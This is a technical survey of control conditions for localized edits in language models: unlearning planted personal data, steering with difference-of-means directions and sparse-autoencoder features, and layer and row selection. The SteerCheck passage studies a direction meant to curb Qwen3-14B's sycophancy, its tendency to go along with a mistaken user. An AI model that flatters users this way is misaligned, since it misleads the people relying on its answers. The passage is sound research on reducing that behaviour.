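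Lee and colleagues also considered whether the objectives were too indirect to benefit from the right location. In Llama, they trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the target facts. The random region came about as close to those outputs as the storage region did. In a further test on synthetic personal records, the areas were 0.482 for the storage region and 0.473 for the random region (p = 0.44).

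### Why the two results differ

The two experiments test different kinds of localization. The fact-lookup set performs a particular step in the computation, whereas Lee and colleagues' storage region is a random set of vectors that were trainable when the model learned the facts. Even accurate knowledge of where training stored a fact may not help. Qian and colleagues planted synthetic facts through known sets of weights, and their localization score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the place where a fact was stored was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts. Unlearning through a LoRA adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36, so always using the adapter would have worked better than unlearning each fact where it was stored.

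Matching may explain even more of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues drew both regions from the whole model, so both contained the same type of part and, on average, the same share of every layer. This cancelled out any benefit from choosing good layers. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the random MLP blocks could come from any depth, so a benefit from early layers counted in favour of localization. Both results could be correct if the choice of layer affects an edit but the choice of vectors within a layer does not.

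The studies also measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues used extraction strength, which keeps the original question and supplies part of the answer, while Guo and colleagues found the clearest advantage of fact lookup in multiple-choice questions. A change of format or a relearning test might reveal a difference between Lee and colleagues' two regions. Tuning probably matters less. Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate for both regions, which is fairly safe because the regions were statistically alike, but Guo and colleagues' borrowed rates could have worsened the results of their random arms.

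Some evidence from image classifiers favours localization for both unlearning and accuracy. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues found that choosing fixed layers, such as the deepest or shallowest, gave either good unlearning or good accuracy but not both. Choosing parameters by their relation to the data being removed gave a better balance. However, the fixed rules selected whole layers, while the data-dependent methods selected channels or single weights, so part of the advantage may come from selecting smaller units.

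For language models, Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that editing the fact-lookup layers makes new answers carry over to other question formats, but much less evidence that each fact needs its own localization. In the sports tasks, they used the same early MLP blocks for every athlete in a given model, and a fixed rule could specify those blocks. A random set of blocks cannot come from the same layers as the located set, so a researcher could instead edit each of the other 22 runs of six adjacent MLP blocks in Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, and compare multiple-choice scores at equal retention.

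## Using models whose storage location is known

A tie between a targeted edit and a matched random one has three possible explanations. Where the model stores the knowledge may not matter for this edit. Localization may have picked the wrong place. Or the experiment may lack assay sensitivity, because the edit was too crude or the outcome too noisy to show a real benefit.

The first unlearning experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which random value vectors did at least as well as located ones, has this ambiguity. They repeated it in Llama with one of the localization methods, using a smaller target set, then a different objective, then single weights instead of whole vectors. The located and random arms never differed by more than 0.005 in area under the curve. But because these repeats all used the same localization method, they can't show whether it found the right location.

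A researcher can control where a model stores new facts by choosing some weights, freezing the rest, and training the model on the facts, so that the chosen weights must store them. An oracle arm of the experiment then edits exactly those weights, simulating perfect localization.

| Oracle against random | Targeted against random | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Location matters, and localization found at least part of it |
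| Better | Tied | Location matters, but localization missed it |
| Tied | Better | Localization found a good place to edit, which isn't the storage location |
| Tied | Tied | Storage location doesn't matter for this edit, or the experiment can't show that it does |

The last row is still ambiguous, because planting a fact guarantees where it is stored but not that editing there helps. A positive control needs an effect that is certain to exist, and planted models can supply one. If all the other weights were frozen during planting, resetting the storage region to its earlier values restores the earlier model exactly, while resetting a region outside it changes nothing. An outcome measure that doesn't distinguish these two edits can't be used to compare subtler ones.

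In Lee and colleagues' second experiment, the storage location is known because only one region of each model changed while it learned the facts to be forgotten. A perfect edit therefore existed within that region. Unlearning there fell far short of that edit and did no better than unlearning elsewhere. This is good evidence that knowing the location did not help with the objectives they tried, but a better objective might still make use of it.

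### Planting sentences in chosen neurons

An earlier study tested localization methods on planted knowledge, without any unlearning. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became well known that year, such as a new coronavirus variant. For each sentence, they randomly chose 1 percent of a model's value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used each localization method to look for the corresponding neurons. The table shows the percentage of these neurons that each method found when it selected 1 percent of the neurons in each layer.

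| Method | How it scores a neuron | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns a nearly on-or-off mask that preserves the sentence with few neurons | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | Learns a mask with intermediate values | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Zero-Out | Switches off one neuron at a time | 4.1 | – |
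| Activations | Multiplies the activation by the length of the value vector | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Random | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method beat chance, but even the best ones picked mostly wrong neurons. Activations, one of the weakest methods, is also one of the three that Lee and colleagues compared with random selection. It may have failed to beat random vectors there at least partly because it didn't find the right ones.

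### Personal data in scattered weights

*LACUNA*, released in July 2026, extends the idea to larger amounts of knowledge and to unlearning. It divides 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups and assigns each group its own mask, a random 5 percent of the individual weights in a one-billion- or seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. The masks do not overlap, and they exclude the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks.

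The profiles were mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Training examples from a profile could change only the weights in that group's mask. Ordinary text could change every weight, so the rest of the model kept learning alongside the planted data, unlike in the experiments by Chang et al. and Lee et al. General ability stayed close to that of the original models. A classifier trained to recognize masked weights did little better than guessing, so an unlearning method is unlikely to find them by an obvious trace.

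The model should forget three groups and keep three. The questions cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences. Each field has 100 profiles to forget and 100 to keep, all of which the model had demonstrably memorized.

*LACUNA* measures localization precision with ROC AUC. After unlearning, it scores each weight by how much the weight changed, or by how far that change reversed the effect of planting. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each method's result uses whichever type of score gives it the higher AUC.

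The benchmark includes three existing methods. SimNPO trains every weight with a simplified version of NPO. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, edits a few early-to-middle layers. The oracle, OracleGrad, can change only the weights in the true forget mask. Its simple objective, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on the facts to keep.

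On email addresses in the smaller model, precision was 0.515 for SimNPO, 0.500 for both AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and 0.915 for the oracle. The oracle's high precision is expected because it could change only the masked weights. It probably falls short of 1 because some of those weights hardly moved.

The scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex are weak evidence of whether they could find knowledge concentrated in a few components. The masks are scattered at random, so every large component in the masked layers contains about the same share of the planted data. A set of 4,000 weights would include about 600 from the forget mask, give or take 23. No layer, module or neuron is therefore a better choice than another. A method could reach a high score only by changing the right individual weights within a component, which neither method was designed to do.

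### Forgetting, retention and relearning

The next table shows the percentage of answer tokens the models still got right on the facts they were meant to forget, so lower is better.

| Field | Model | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1B | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Email address | 7B | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Phone number | 1B | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
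| Phone number | 7B | 29.5 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Birth city | 1B | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Birth city | 7B | 46.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Driver's licence | 1B | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Driver's licence | 7B | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The oracle clearly beat SimNPO on email addresses and did somewhat better on birth cities. It had no meaningful advantage on driver's licences, and SimNPO removed more on phone numbers. The phone-number difference may not matter much, because a model that had never seen the numbers would still get some digits right by luck. MemFlex closely matched the oracle in the larger model even though its precision was no better than chance, so a model can stop giving the answers without any special change to the weights that store them.

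The oracle's advantage is more consistent in what it preserved. It kept 100 percent of the answer tokens on the retained facts in all eight cases, and the model gave those answers a probability of at least 99.6 percent. MemFlex kept at least 96.9 percent of the tokens, but the probability of those answers never exceeded 34.1 percent and was near zero for some fields. SimNPO kept the retained facts in seven of the eight cases, but it lowered the larger model's score on the MMLU exam by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle changed that score by at most 1.5.

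The relearning test briefly fine-tunes each unlearned model on data about other invented people, then counts how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leak at least once in 200 attempts. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, and SimNPO fell in between. On the numerical fields, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did. In one comparison, the two leaked driver's licences for exactly the same profiles, which suggests that some facts are hard to remove wherever the edit is made. Unexpectedly, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

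### The missing random mask

The benchmark's creators conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the oracle differs from SimNPO in three ways. It has a different objective, it may change only 15 percent of the eligible weights, and those are the right 15 percent. The total difference is

oracle − SimNPO = objective effect + restriction effect + placement effect

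Separating the terms requires two more arms, both using gradient difference. One would train all the weights, and the other only those selected by random masks the same size as the forget mask. *LACUNA* includes neither. Restricting training to a subset of the weights could itself have a large effect, since freezing 85 percent of them might prevent damage like SimNPO's collapse on MMLU, regardless of which 15 percent were trained.

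The cleanest comparison uses random masks drawn from the 70 percent of eligible weights outside the six planted groups. A mask drawn from all eligible weights would include about 15 percent of the storage weights, which would weaken the contrast. The mask that stores the retained facts is the right size and could be used instead of a random one, but training there would probably damage those facts and make the oracle look better than it should.

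Lee and colleagues got equal results from editing the storage region and a random region, but this can't fill the gap because they did not test relearning, where the oracle's result on email addresses is most suggestive. An edit outside the storage region might suppress an answer but leave the stored fact intact, so that later training could recover it. Adding the random-mask arm to *LACUNA* and running its relearning test would show whether this happens.

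### Storage and the better place to edit

In September 2026, Qian and colleagues directly tested whether the storage location is the better place to unlearn. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B either by changing some of the model's ordinary weights or by training a LoRA adapter. Their storage score, computed without any unlearning results, distinguished the two methods with a ROC AUC of 0.981 and was in the right direction for 17 of 18 pairs of facts.

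The storage location was still the better place to unlearn only 17 of 36 facts, while the adapter did better for 35. The adapter's average lead under NPO was 0.19 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.22) on a score that subtracts collateral damage from forgetting.

The result of 17 out of 36 follows almost entirely from the adapter winning nearly every comparison, although it looks like chance. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the 18 pairs suggest, and the adapter won all but one comparison, storage location could match the winner only 17 or 19 times, depending on where the exceptional fact was stored. No localization method could have done better, because the winner hardly varied.

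Where a fact was stored might still have affected the size of the adapter's lead. If the lead were larger for facts stored in the adapter, knowing the location would be useful even though the adapter nearly always came first. The correlation between the storage score and the adapter's lead was −0.23, with an approximate 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 0.11 across 36 facts. That interval is too wide to show whether storage affected the lead.

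Using an adapter changes the kind of edit as well as which weights are edited. Both edits had the same training procedure and about six million editable weights, but adapters and ordinary weights often need different learning rates, so part of the adapter's lead may come from settings that suited it better. The experiment is strong evidence against the rule "edit where the fact is stored", but weaker evidence about the effect of location itself.

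### Scoring the edit instead of the fact

If storage is a poor guide, a researcher can try to predict the effect of the edit itself. Qian and colleagues' Intervention Score does this for each group of weights g, which in their main comparisons is a single value vector. Let u be the direction in which the first step of unlearning would subtract from the weights. For a set of test texts q, let

e(g, q) = −(gradient of the loss on q, within g) · (u, within g)

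For a small step confined to g, the loss on q changes by approximately the step size times e(g, q). A positive value means the model would get worse at those texts. The score combines four sets of texts:

score(g) = [e(g, forget) − max(e(g, retain), e(g, protected), 0)] / (|e(g, neutral)| + ε)

The retain and protected texts cover abilities that the edit should leave alone, and the neutral texts show whether the edit would disturb the model in general. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one vector has effects of 0.8 on the forget texts, 0.2 on retain, 0.3 on protected and 0.4 on neutral. Its score is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.25. Another vector has effects of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, so its score is (1.0 − 0.9)/0.4 = 0.25. The second would cause slightly more forgetting but far more damage. Like attribution patching, the method relies on a straight-line estimate, so it may be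 inaccurate for training that runs for 200 steps.

The highest-scoring vectors form the target set. The full method includes one chance to revise that set, which comes after 160 of the 200 steps in one of the experiments. It first swaps 1 percent of the vectors and runs for 20 steps. If the gain passes a threshold, it compares swaps of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent by running each to the end, and keeps whichever set, including the unchanged one, gives the highest final score. In one set of 12 runs, revision gave six improvements, six ties and no losses. Losses were impossible because the method selects on the same score that the evaluation reports.

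The full method was ahead of other selection rules in 19 of 20 comparisons on a TOFU-derived dataset of fictional authors. The table shows its lead over four of the ten rules.

| Rule | Lead under NPO | Lead under SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| WAGLE, based on weight attribution | +0.136 | +0.298 |
| Storage score | +0.033 | +0.162 |
| Random | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| FILA, based on Fisher information | +0.003 | −0.001 |

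The leads over random selection and FILA are practically ties. Without the revision step, the lead over random selection shrinks to 0.003 and 0.002. Qian and colleagues caution that these leads add together results from separate evaluations, so they are not paired comparisons. On this dataset, the main benefit of using the score was avoiding the losses caused by other rules' bad choices, and random selection avoided most of those losses without needing a score.

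The placement effect was much larger on the seven-billion-parameter *LACUNA* model. There, the fixed version of the method averaged 4.19 across the two objectives, compared with 3.07 for random selection and 3.66 for the storage score. The closest methods were MemFlex at 4.06 and Projected Causal at 3.93, and the intervals for the fixed version's differences from both include zero.

The full method also beat three selected rules under each objective, by 0.43 to 0.85 with NPO and 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO. These leads are not much larger than the variation between sets of runs. For example, Projected Causal trailed the full method by 0.43 under NPO, but its own NPO average differed by 0.78 between two sets of runs (6.54 and 5.76).

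With gradient difference as the objective, five of the eight other rules had higher averages than the new method across the four fields. Projected Causal had the highest, 7.1 points above the new method. Most of that gap came from birth cities, where all eight rules did better than the new method. Without birth cities, the new method led Projected Causal by 0.014 points, but it trailed by 0.86 when Qian and colleagues repeated the runs with new seeds. The best selection rule evidently depends on the objective and the kind of fact, so a comparison on one field would have been misleading about which rule was best.

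### How the findings fit together

The oracle's success is compatible with the adapter's. *LACUNA* shows that an edit confined to the storage weights can work very well. Qian and colleagues show that another edit can work better, and Lee and colleagues show that the same edit can work equally well in weights that never stored the facts. If all three results hold, the storage location is a good enough place to edit, but not the best or the only one.

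The comparison of selection rules on *LACUNA* supports this reading. Almost every value vector in the model contains the same share of planted weights, so a rule can't gain by choosing vectors with more of the stored data. Several rules still beat random selection by a wide margin, so they must have selected vectors that were useful for some other reason, perhaps because those vectors were especially active when the model answered the questions.

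### Does planted knowledge resemble ordinary knowledge?

Models seem to have difficulty storing facts in small random subsets of their weights. *LACUNA* tried masks of 1 and 2 percent, and neither model memorized enough to be usable. Even at 5 percent, the models learned fewer profiles than when every weight could change. Training without a mask can use whichever weights suit the fact, including those that already support related knowledge.

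Research on memorized text suggests that naturally stored information is harder to isolate. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which recall of a memorized paragraph depended on many triggers spread through its opening words and on the model's general ability to continue a text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares artificial strings with passages that resemble ordinary training text. Localizing with integrated gradients limited the damage to the model in both cases but did not reliably remove the natural-looking passages. The paper's mathematical analysis finds that gradient descent tends toward solutions in which memorization and general ability share a mechanism.

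Chang and colleagues, however, provide some evidence that planted knowledge can at least identify the better localization methods. Besides planting sentences, they collected passages that models had memorized during ordinary pretraining, switched off the neurons that each method located, and measured how much of each passage survived. The five methods ranked in the same order as on the planted sentences. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete erased 57.7 percent of the target tokens on average. But it also harmed other memorized passages, which means that natural memories shared neurons. In *LACUNA*, by contrast, the facts to forget and the facts to keep have separate weights by design.

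This separation should make localized unlearning easier than it would be in an ordinary model, so a win for the oracle is best read as an upper limit on what localization could achieve. A tie is stronger evidence against localization, because knowing the location didn't improve the edit even under favourable conditions. Lee and colleagues warn that their tie may not extend to models trained without frozen weights, though they chose a storage region large enough to learn about as well as the whole model.

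Scattered masks, by contrast, put methods that choose whole components at a disadvantage. If ordinary facts concentrate in certain layers or neurons, a benchmark that spreads them evenly removes the pattern those methods are meant to find. *LACUNA* also tested masks made of complete attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized about as much with these masks as with scattered ones. A benchmark built on these masks would test component-level localization fairly, and random sets of other heads and neurons would provide the missing control.

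## Controls when the target is a direction or a learned feature

Some edits target a direction in activation space instead of a set of weights. Steering attention heads towards true answers was one example. In the residual stream, a direction v is a list of numbers as long as the stream's vector x, scaled to length 1. The edit either adds the direction or removes it:

addition: x′ = x + αv

removal: x′ = x − (v · x)v

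α sets the strength of the edit. Researchers can also build such an edit into the weights. *WAQS* (2026) describes directional ablation, which projects a direction out of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into small weight changes across many components.

Matching controls to the target by parameter count is useless here because every direction matches. Any direction in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, and ablating any of them changes the same matrices. But directions can differ greatly in how much ablating them disrupts the model, and in whether the model's activations vary along them at all.

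A learned feature is a direction that usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained to copy a model's activations through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc), x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Training minimizes the copying error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry z_j is how strongly feature j fires on a token, and row j of W_dec is the feature's direction. To steer with a feature, the researcher sets z_j to a chosen value, decodes z, and adds back x − x̂, the error from before the edit.

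### A random direction of equal length

The simplest control replaces the located direction with a random one of the same length. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used this control when testing whether models can report changes to their own activations. The team added a concept vector at one of ten numbered tokens in the prompt, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". With concept vectors, Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 48.3, 71.6 and 84.2 percent of trials. With random directions at the same layer and strength, accuracy was 0.84, 6.71 and 0 percent, over 180,000 trials per model.

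The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the models' success. But Zou and colleagues screened a whole vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts that worked best, and chose the layer and strength to suit concept vectors. They did not screen the random directions, so the gap includes the benefit of that selection.

Random directions are also easy to beat because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the located direction and to most other directions the model uses. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B's residual stream.

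A harder control uses directions that reflect how real activations vary. The researcher can take the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts, or draw random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes baselines of both kinds. It also points out that a direction from the current activation to another one includes the negative of the current activation, so the edit partly erases the current activation. Both activations should therefore come from other texts.

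### Equal disruption and shuffled labels

Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disruption. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing three features together damaged 20.8 percent of outputs on control tasks, and suppressing one of them at a similar magnitude damaged 12.5 percent. Random directions of matched size damaged none. A researcher can instead adjust the strength of every direction until each changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on unrelated prompts. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence, κ. For a small edit of strength c,

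κ ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv

where F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. At equal κ, the direction that wins is the one that changes the target behaviour most for a given amount of disruption elsewhere.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used this kind of matching to test a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to go along with a mistaken user. They computed the direction as a difference of means from pairs of opposite answers, as in the truthfulness edit. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on a logit scale. They compared it with 960 random directions from three sources.

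| Source of the random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the tested direction | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of activation space | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight principal components of the activations | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

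The second row helps explain why the first control is so weak. If the tested direction lay entirely within those eight dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value is 0.338, so about nine-tenths of the tested direction's squared length lies in those dimensions. A random direction drawn from the whole space has on average only 0.16 percent (8/5,120) of its squared length in them.

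Directions from the whole space still produced an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5 percent of the tested direction's effect. Someone who compared the edited model only with the unedited model would have attributed that share to the choice of direction.

The shuffled-label control repeats the difference-of-means calculation after randomly swapping the two answers in each pair. This keeps the texts and the method but is supposed to remove the concept. It often fails to. Suppose that every pair's difference pointed exactly the same way. Any shuffle would then give either the original direction or its reverse, unless the swaps cancelled exactly, and rescaling to full length would hide how little of it was left. More generally, if d_i is the difference for pair i and u is the original direction,

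standard deviation of cosine ≈ rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs doesn't appear, so collecting more of them won't help. The formula gives 0.606 for this direction, close to the measured 0.577.

Luo and colleagues set a strict threshold in advance (p = 0.01), and the tested direction narrowly failed to beat the shuffled ones at that threshold (p = 0.016). But all four shuffled directions that beat it had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Researchers should report the cosines between the shuffled directions and the tested one, which require no further model runs. A balanced shuffle, which reverses exactly half of the pairs, also helps because it cancels whatever all the pairs have in common.

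Luo and colleagues used balanced shuffles in a positive control, which tested a direction that makes a model continue English text in French. This direction beat all three kinds of random direction in both models they tried, so a direction can pass their strict test. Those passes depend on the two orders of each pair being equally likely, and a slight imbalance could turn them into failures.

A direction can beat random directions even when other directions work nearly as well. Among the 960 directions, those with a cosine of about 0.30 to the tested direction had 73 percent of its effect, and those at about 0.49 had 85 percent. This analysis came after the main test and covers one behaviour at one layer, but it suggests that a fairly rough estimate of the direction would have produced most of the effect.

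Comparison with random directions also can't show whether a direction does what its label says. Luo and colleagues tested anti-sycophancy directions in two models on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. Under both scoring methods, both models did better when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, they also did worse when the user was right, as would be expected if the direction had simply made them more contrary.

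### Why the average of random directions says little

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran similar controls on a larger scale, with seven behaviours in four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength of each steering edit on validation data, then froze 109 settings and compared each with 20 random directions of each kind. Difference-of-means steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random directions matched on length, 0.001 for those with shuffled labels and about 0.003 for those matched on KL divergence.

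The random averages were likely to be near zero in any case, so this result is less decisive than it looks. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, and small edits along the two have roughly opposite effects, which cancel in the average. When the average is near zero, the placement effect equals almost the whole effect of the edit, however good or bad the control is.

The spread of the random results is more informative. The tested direction's result exceeded the 97.5th percentile of results from length-matched directions in 96 percent of settings, from KL-matched directions in 84 percent, and from shuffled directions in 72 percent. With 20 draws, that percentile lies just below the highest result. A researcher could also use tuning data to choose the better sign for each random direction, as with any other setting.

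### Random features that fire as often

Removing a feature that never fires changes nothing, so a control feature should fire about as often and as strongly as the located one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares a set of features that support learning from examples in the prompt with 20 control sets matched on size and on both of these properties. In every case, removing the located set lowered accuracy more than removing a control set did on average. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the total contribution instead, adding random features until their combined vector is about as long as that of the located features.

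Matching features more closely leaves more of them without a partner. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes pairing features whose firing-frequency ranks differ by no more than a fixed number of percentile points. A limit of 5 points reduced the standardized difference in frequency from 0.715 to 0.034 but left 45 percent of the features unmatched. A limit of 20 points kept 86 percent of them but left a difference of 0.165. The unmatched features probably have unusual firing rates, so results from a strict match may not apply to them.

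Matched control features can still be too easy to beat. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), removing control features of similar magnitude had practically no effect on the measured output. Most features are unrelated to any particular word, however strongly they activate. Features that the selection method ranked slightly lower make a harder comparison.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B with 32 sets of features, each combining the 50 top-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did. With 32 sets, some could do so by chance, so this is only modest evidence against the ranking.

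Steering results may depend on the score used to select features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features chosen for their effect on the output steer well, while features chosen for the text that activates them steer poorly. If the selected features steer only as well as random ones, the researcher may have used the wrong kind of score.

### Methods that need no feature dictionary

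A control that edits random features can show that the choice of feature mattered, but not that the autoencoder was worth training. To test that, the experiment also needs to include methods that could achieve the same edit without an autoencoder, such as a difference-of-means direction, an instruction in the prompt or ordinary fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues compared a difference of means and the direction of a trained probe with four ways of selecting SAE features. The table gives the percentage of successful outputs.

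| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Probe | SAE features, worst to best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 to 70.0 |
| Llama 2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1 to 65.6 |
| Llama 2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3 to 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 to 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4 to 50.0 |
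| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3 to 73.8 |

SAE features beat the difference of means in five of the six rows, though sometimes by very little. The result depends heavily on how the features are selected, and reporting only the best of the four selection methods gives SAE features an advantage. The comparison also leaves out prompting and fine-tuning.

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes both. A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines and that prompting was far ahead.

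Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by comparing when each one fired with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and they chose a strength for each feature separately. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's LoRA result but remained behind prompting. Their procedure keeps the 50 best matches between features and labels, so it tests concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, and the SAE may not have one for the particular concept someone needs.

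*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also found that prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, although its own method beat difference-of-means steering by 0.36 to 0.47 points. Beating difference-of-means steering is therefore a low bar on this benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging how well SAEs capture concepts, but not for someone who only wants the model to talk about a topic such as baseball.

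### Features for choosing layers in Gemma-3-4B-IT

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried two ways of using SAE features to edit weights. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 3,865 number theory problems with LoRA and took the resulting change in the weights, ΔW, as their update. They then used the features either to filter the update or to choose which layers received it.

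Lei and colleagues filtered the update ΔW by projecting it onto the directions of features that respond to number theory. This kept 2.1 percent of the update's norm with 16,384 features per layer and 3.5 percent with 262,144. The best filtered update raised accuracy on 540 number theory questions from 29.6 to 33.9 percent, which chance could explain (p = 0.13). None of the other six mathematics subjects improved significantly either.

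Lei and colleagues blame a mismatch between directions in activation space and changes in weight space. A random projection would have been a useful control. The model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so projecting the update onto k random directions would keep about √(k/2,560) of its norm. The filtered settings are labelled "rank-3". If that means three directions, random ones would have kept 3.4 percent, about as much as the features did. The features would then be no better aligned with the update than chance, as the mismatch explanation predicts, but most of the loss would come from keeping so few directions. The filtered edit was also far smaller than the unfiltered one, and scaling it up to the same size would show whether its content or its size was at fault.

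To choose layers, they computed each feature's ratio of average activation on number theory to average activation on other subjects, then scored each layer by its highest ratio. They added the unfiltered update to the 14 layers that scored at least 4. Accuracy on number theory rose to 39.4 percent, and accuracy on four other subjects also improved significantly. The next table compares the layer sets, each at its best strength. Some of the accuracies are calculated from reported z-scores.

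| Layers that received the update | Number of layers | Number theory accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.6 |
| All | 34 | 30.0 |
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | 36.3 |
| Score of at least 4 | 14 | 39.4 |
| Score of at least 4, without layers 30–32 | 11 | 38.9 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | 31.7 |
| Fixed middle block, layers 17–27 | 11 | 37.0 |

Restricting the update clearly helped, but the evidence that the features were a good way to choose the layers is weak. The fixed middle block, a simple-rule arm, achieved 7.0 of the 9.4 points by which the selected layers beat the full update. The remaining 2.4 points amount to 13 questions out of 540, a difference well within chance. The block also shares nine of its 11 layers with the selected set, so the two edits were mostly the same.

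The selected layers' scores also did not match their importance. Raising the threshold to 4.5 excluded the three lowest-scoring layers and lowered performance by 7.7 points. Excluding layers 30 to 32 instead, which include the highest-scoring layer, lowered it by only 0.5. Lei and colleagues interpret the threshold of 4 as a boundary between specialized and unspecialized layers, but they tried more than 30 configurations, so the best result is probably inflated.

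They did not test random sets of layers. Since the update already exists, testing them would need no further training, only a search for the best strength and an evaluation for each set. Comparing 20 random sets of 14 layers with the set selected using the features would show whether that selection performs better than chance.

### Weight rows that make a model refuse

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, report a clearer success for localization. Their edit sets whole rows of weight matrices to zero, with no retraining. Each row produces one number in a block's computation. They compared seven ways of ranking the rows:

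- random scores
- average weight size
- Wanda, which multiplies weight size by input size
- average activation
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the parts
- integrated gradients
- a consensus of LRP and integrated gradients

Eswar and colleagues first removed the 30 percent of rows that each method ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose to 360,083 with Wanda and 139,874 with average activation, but only to 830 with LRP, 98 with integrated gradients and 66 with the consensus. As a control, they removed the same number of rows from each layer but chose the rows at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 1,301, much higher than the method's own 98. With the layer counts from LRP, it rose to 459, lower than LRP's own 830. LRP's advantage over Wanda and average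 activation therefore came from how many rows it removed from each layer, not from which rows it chose.

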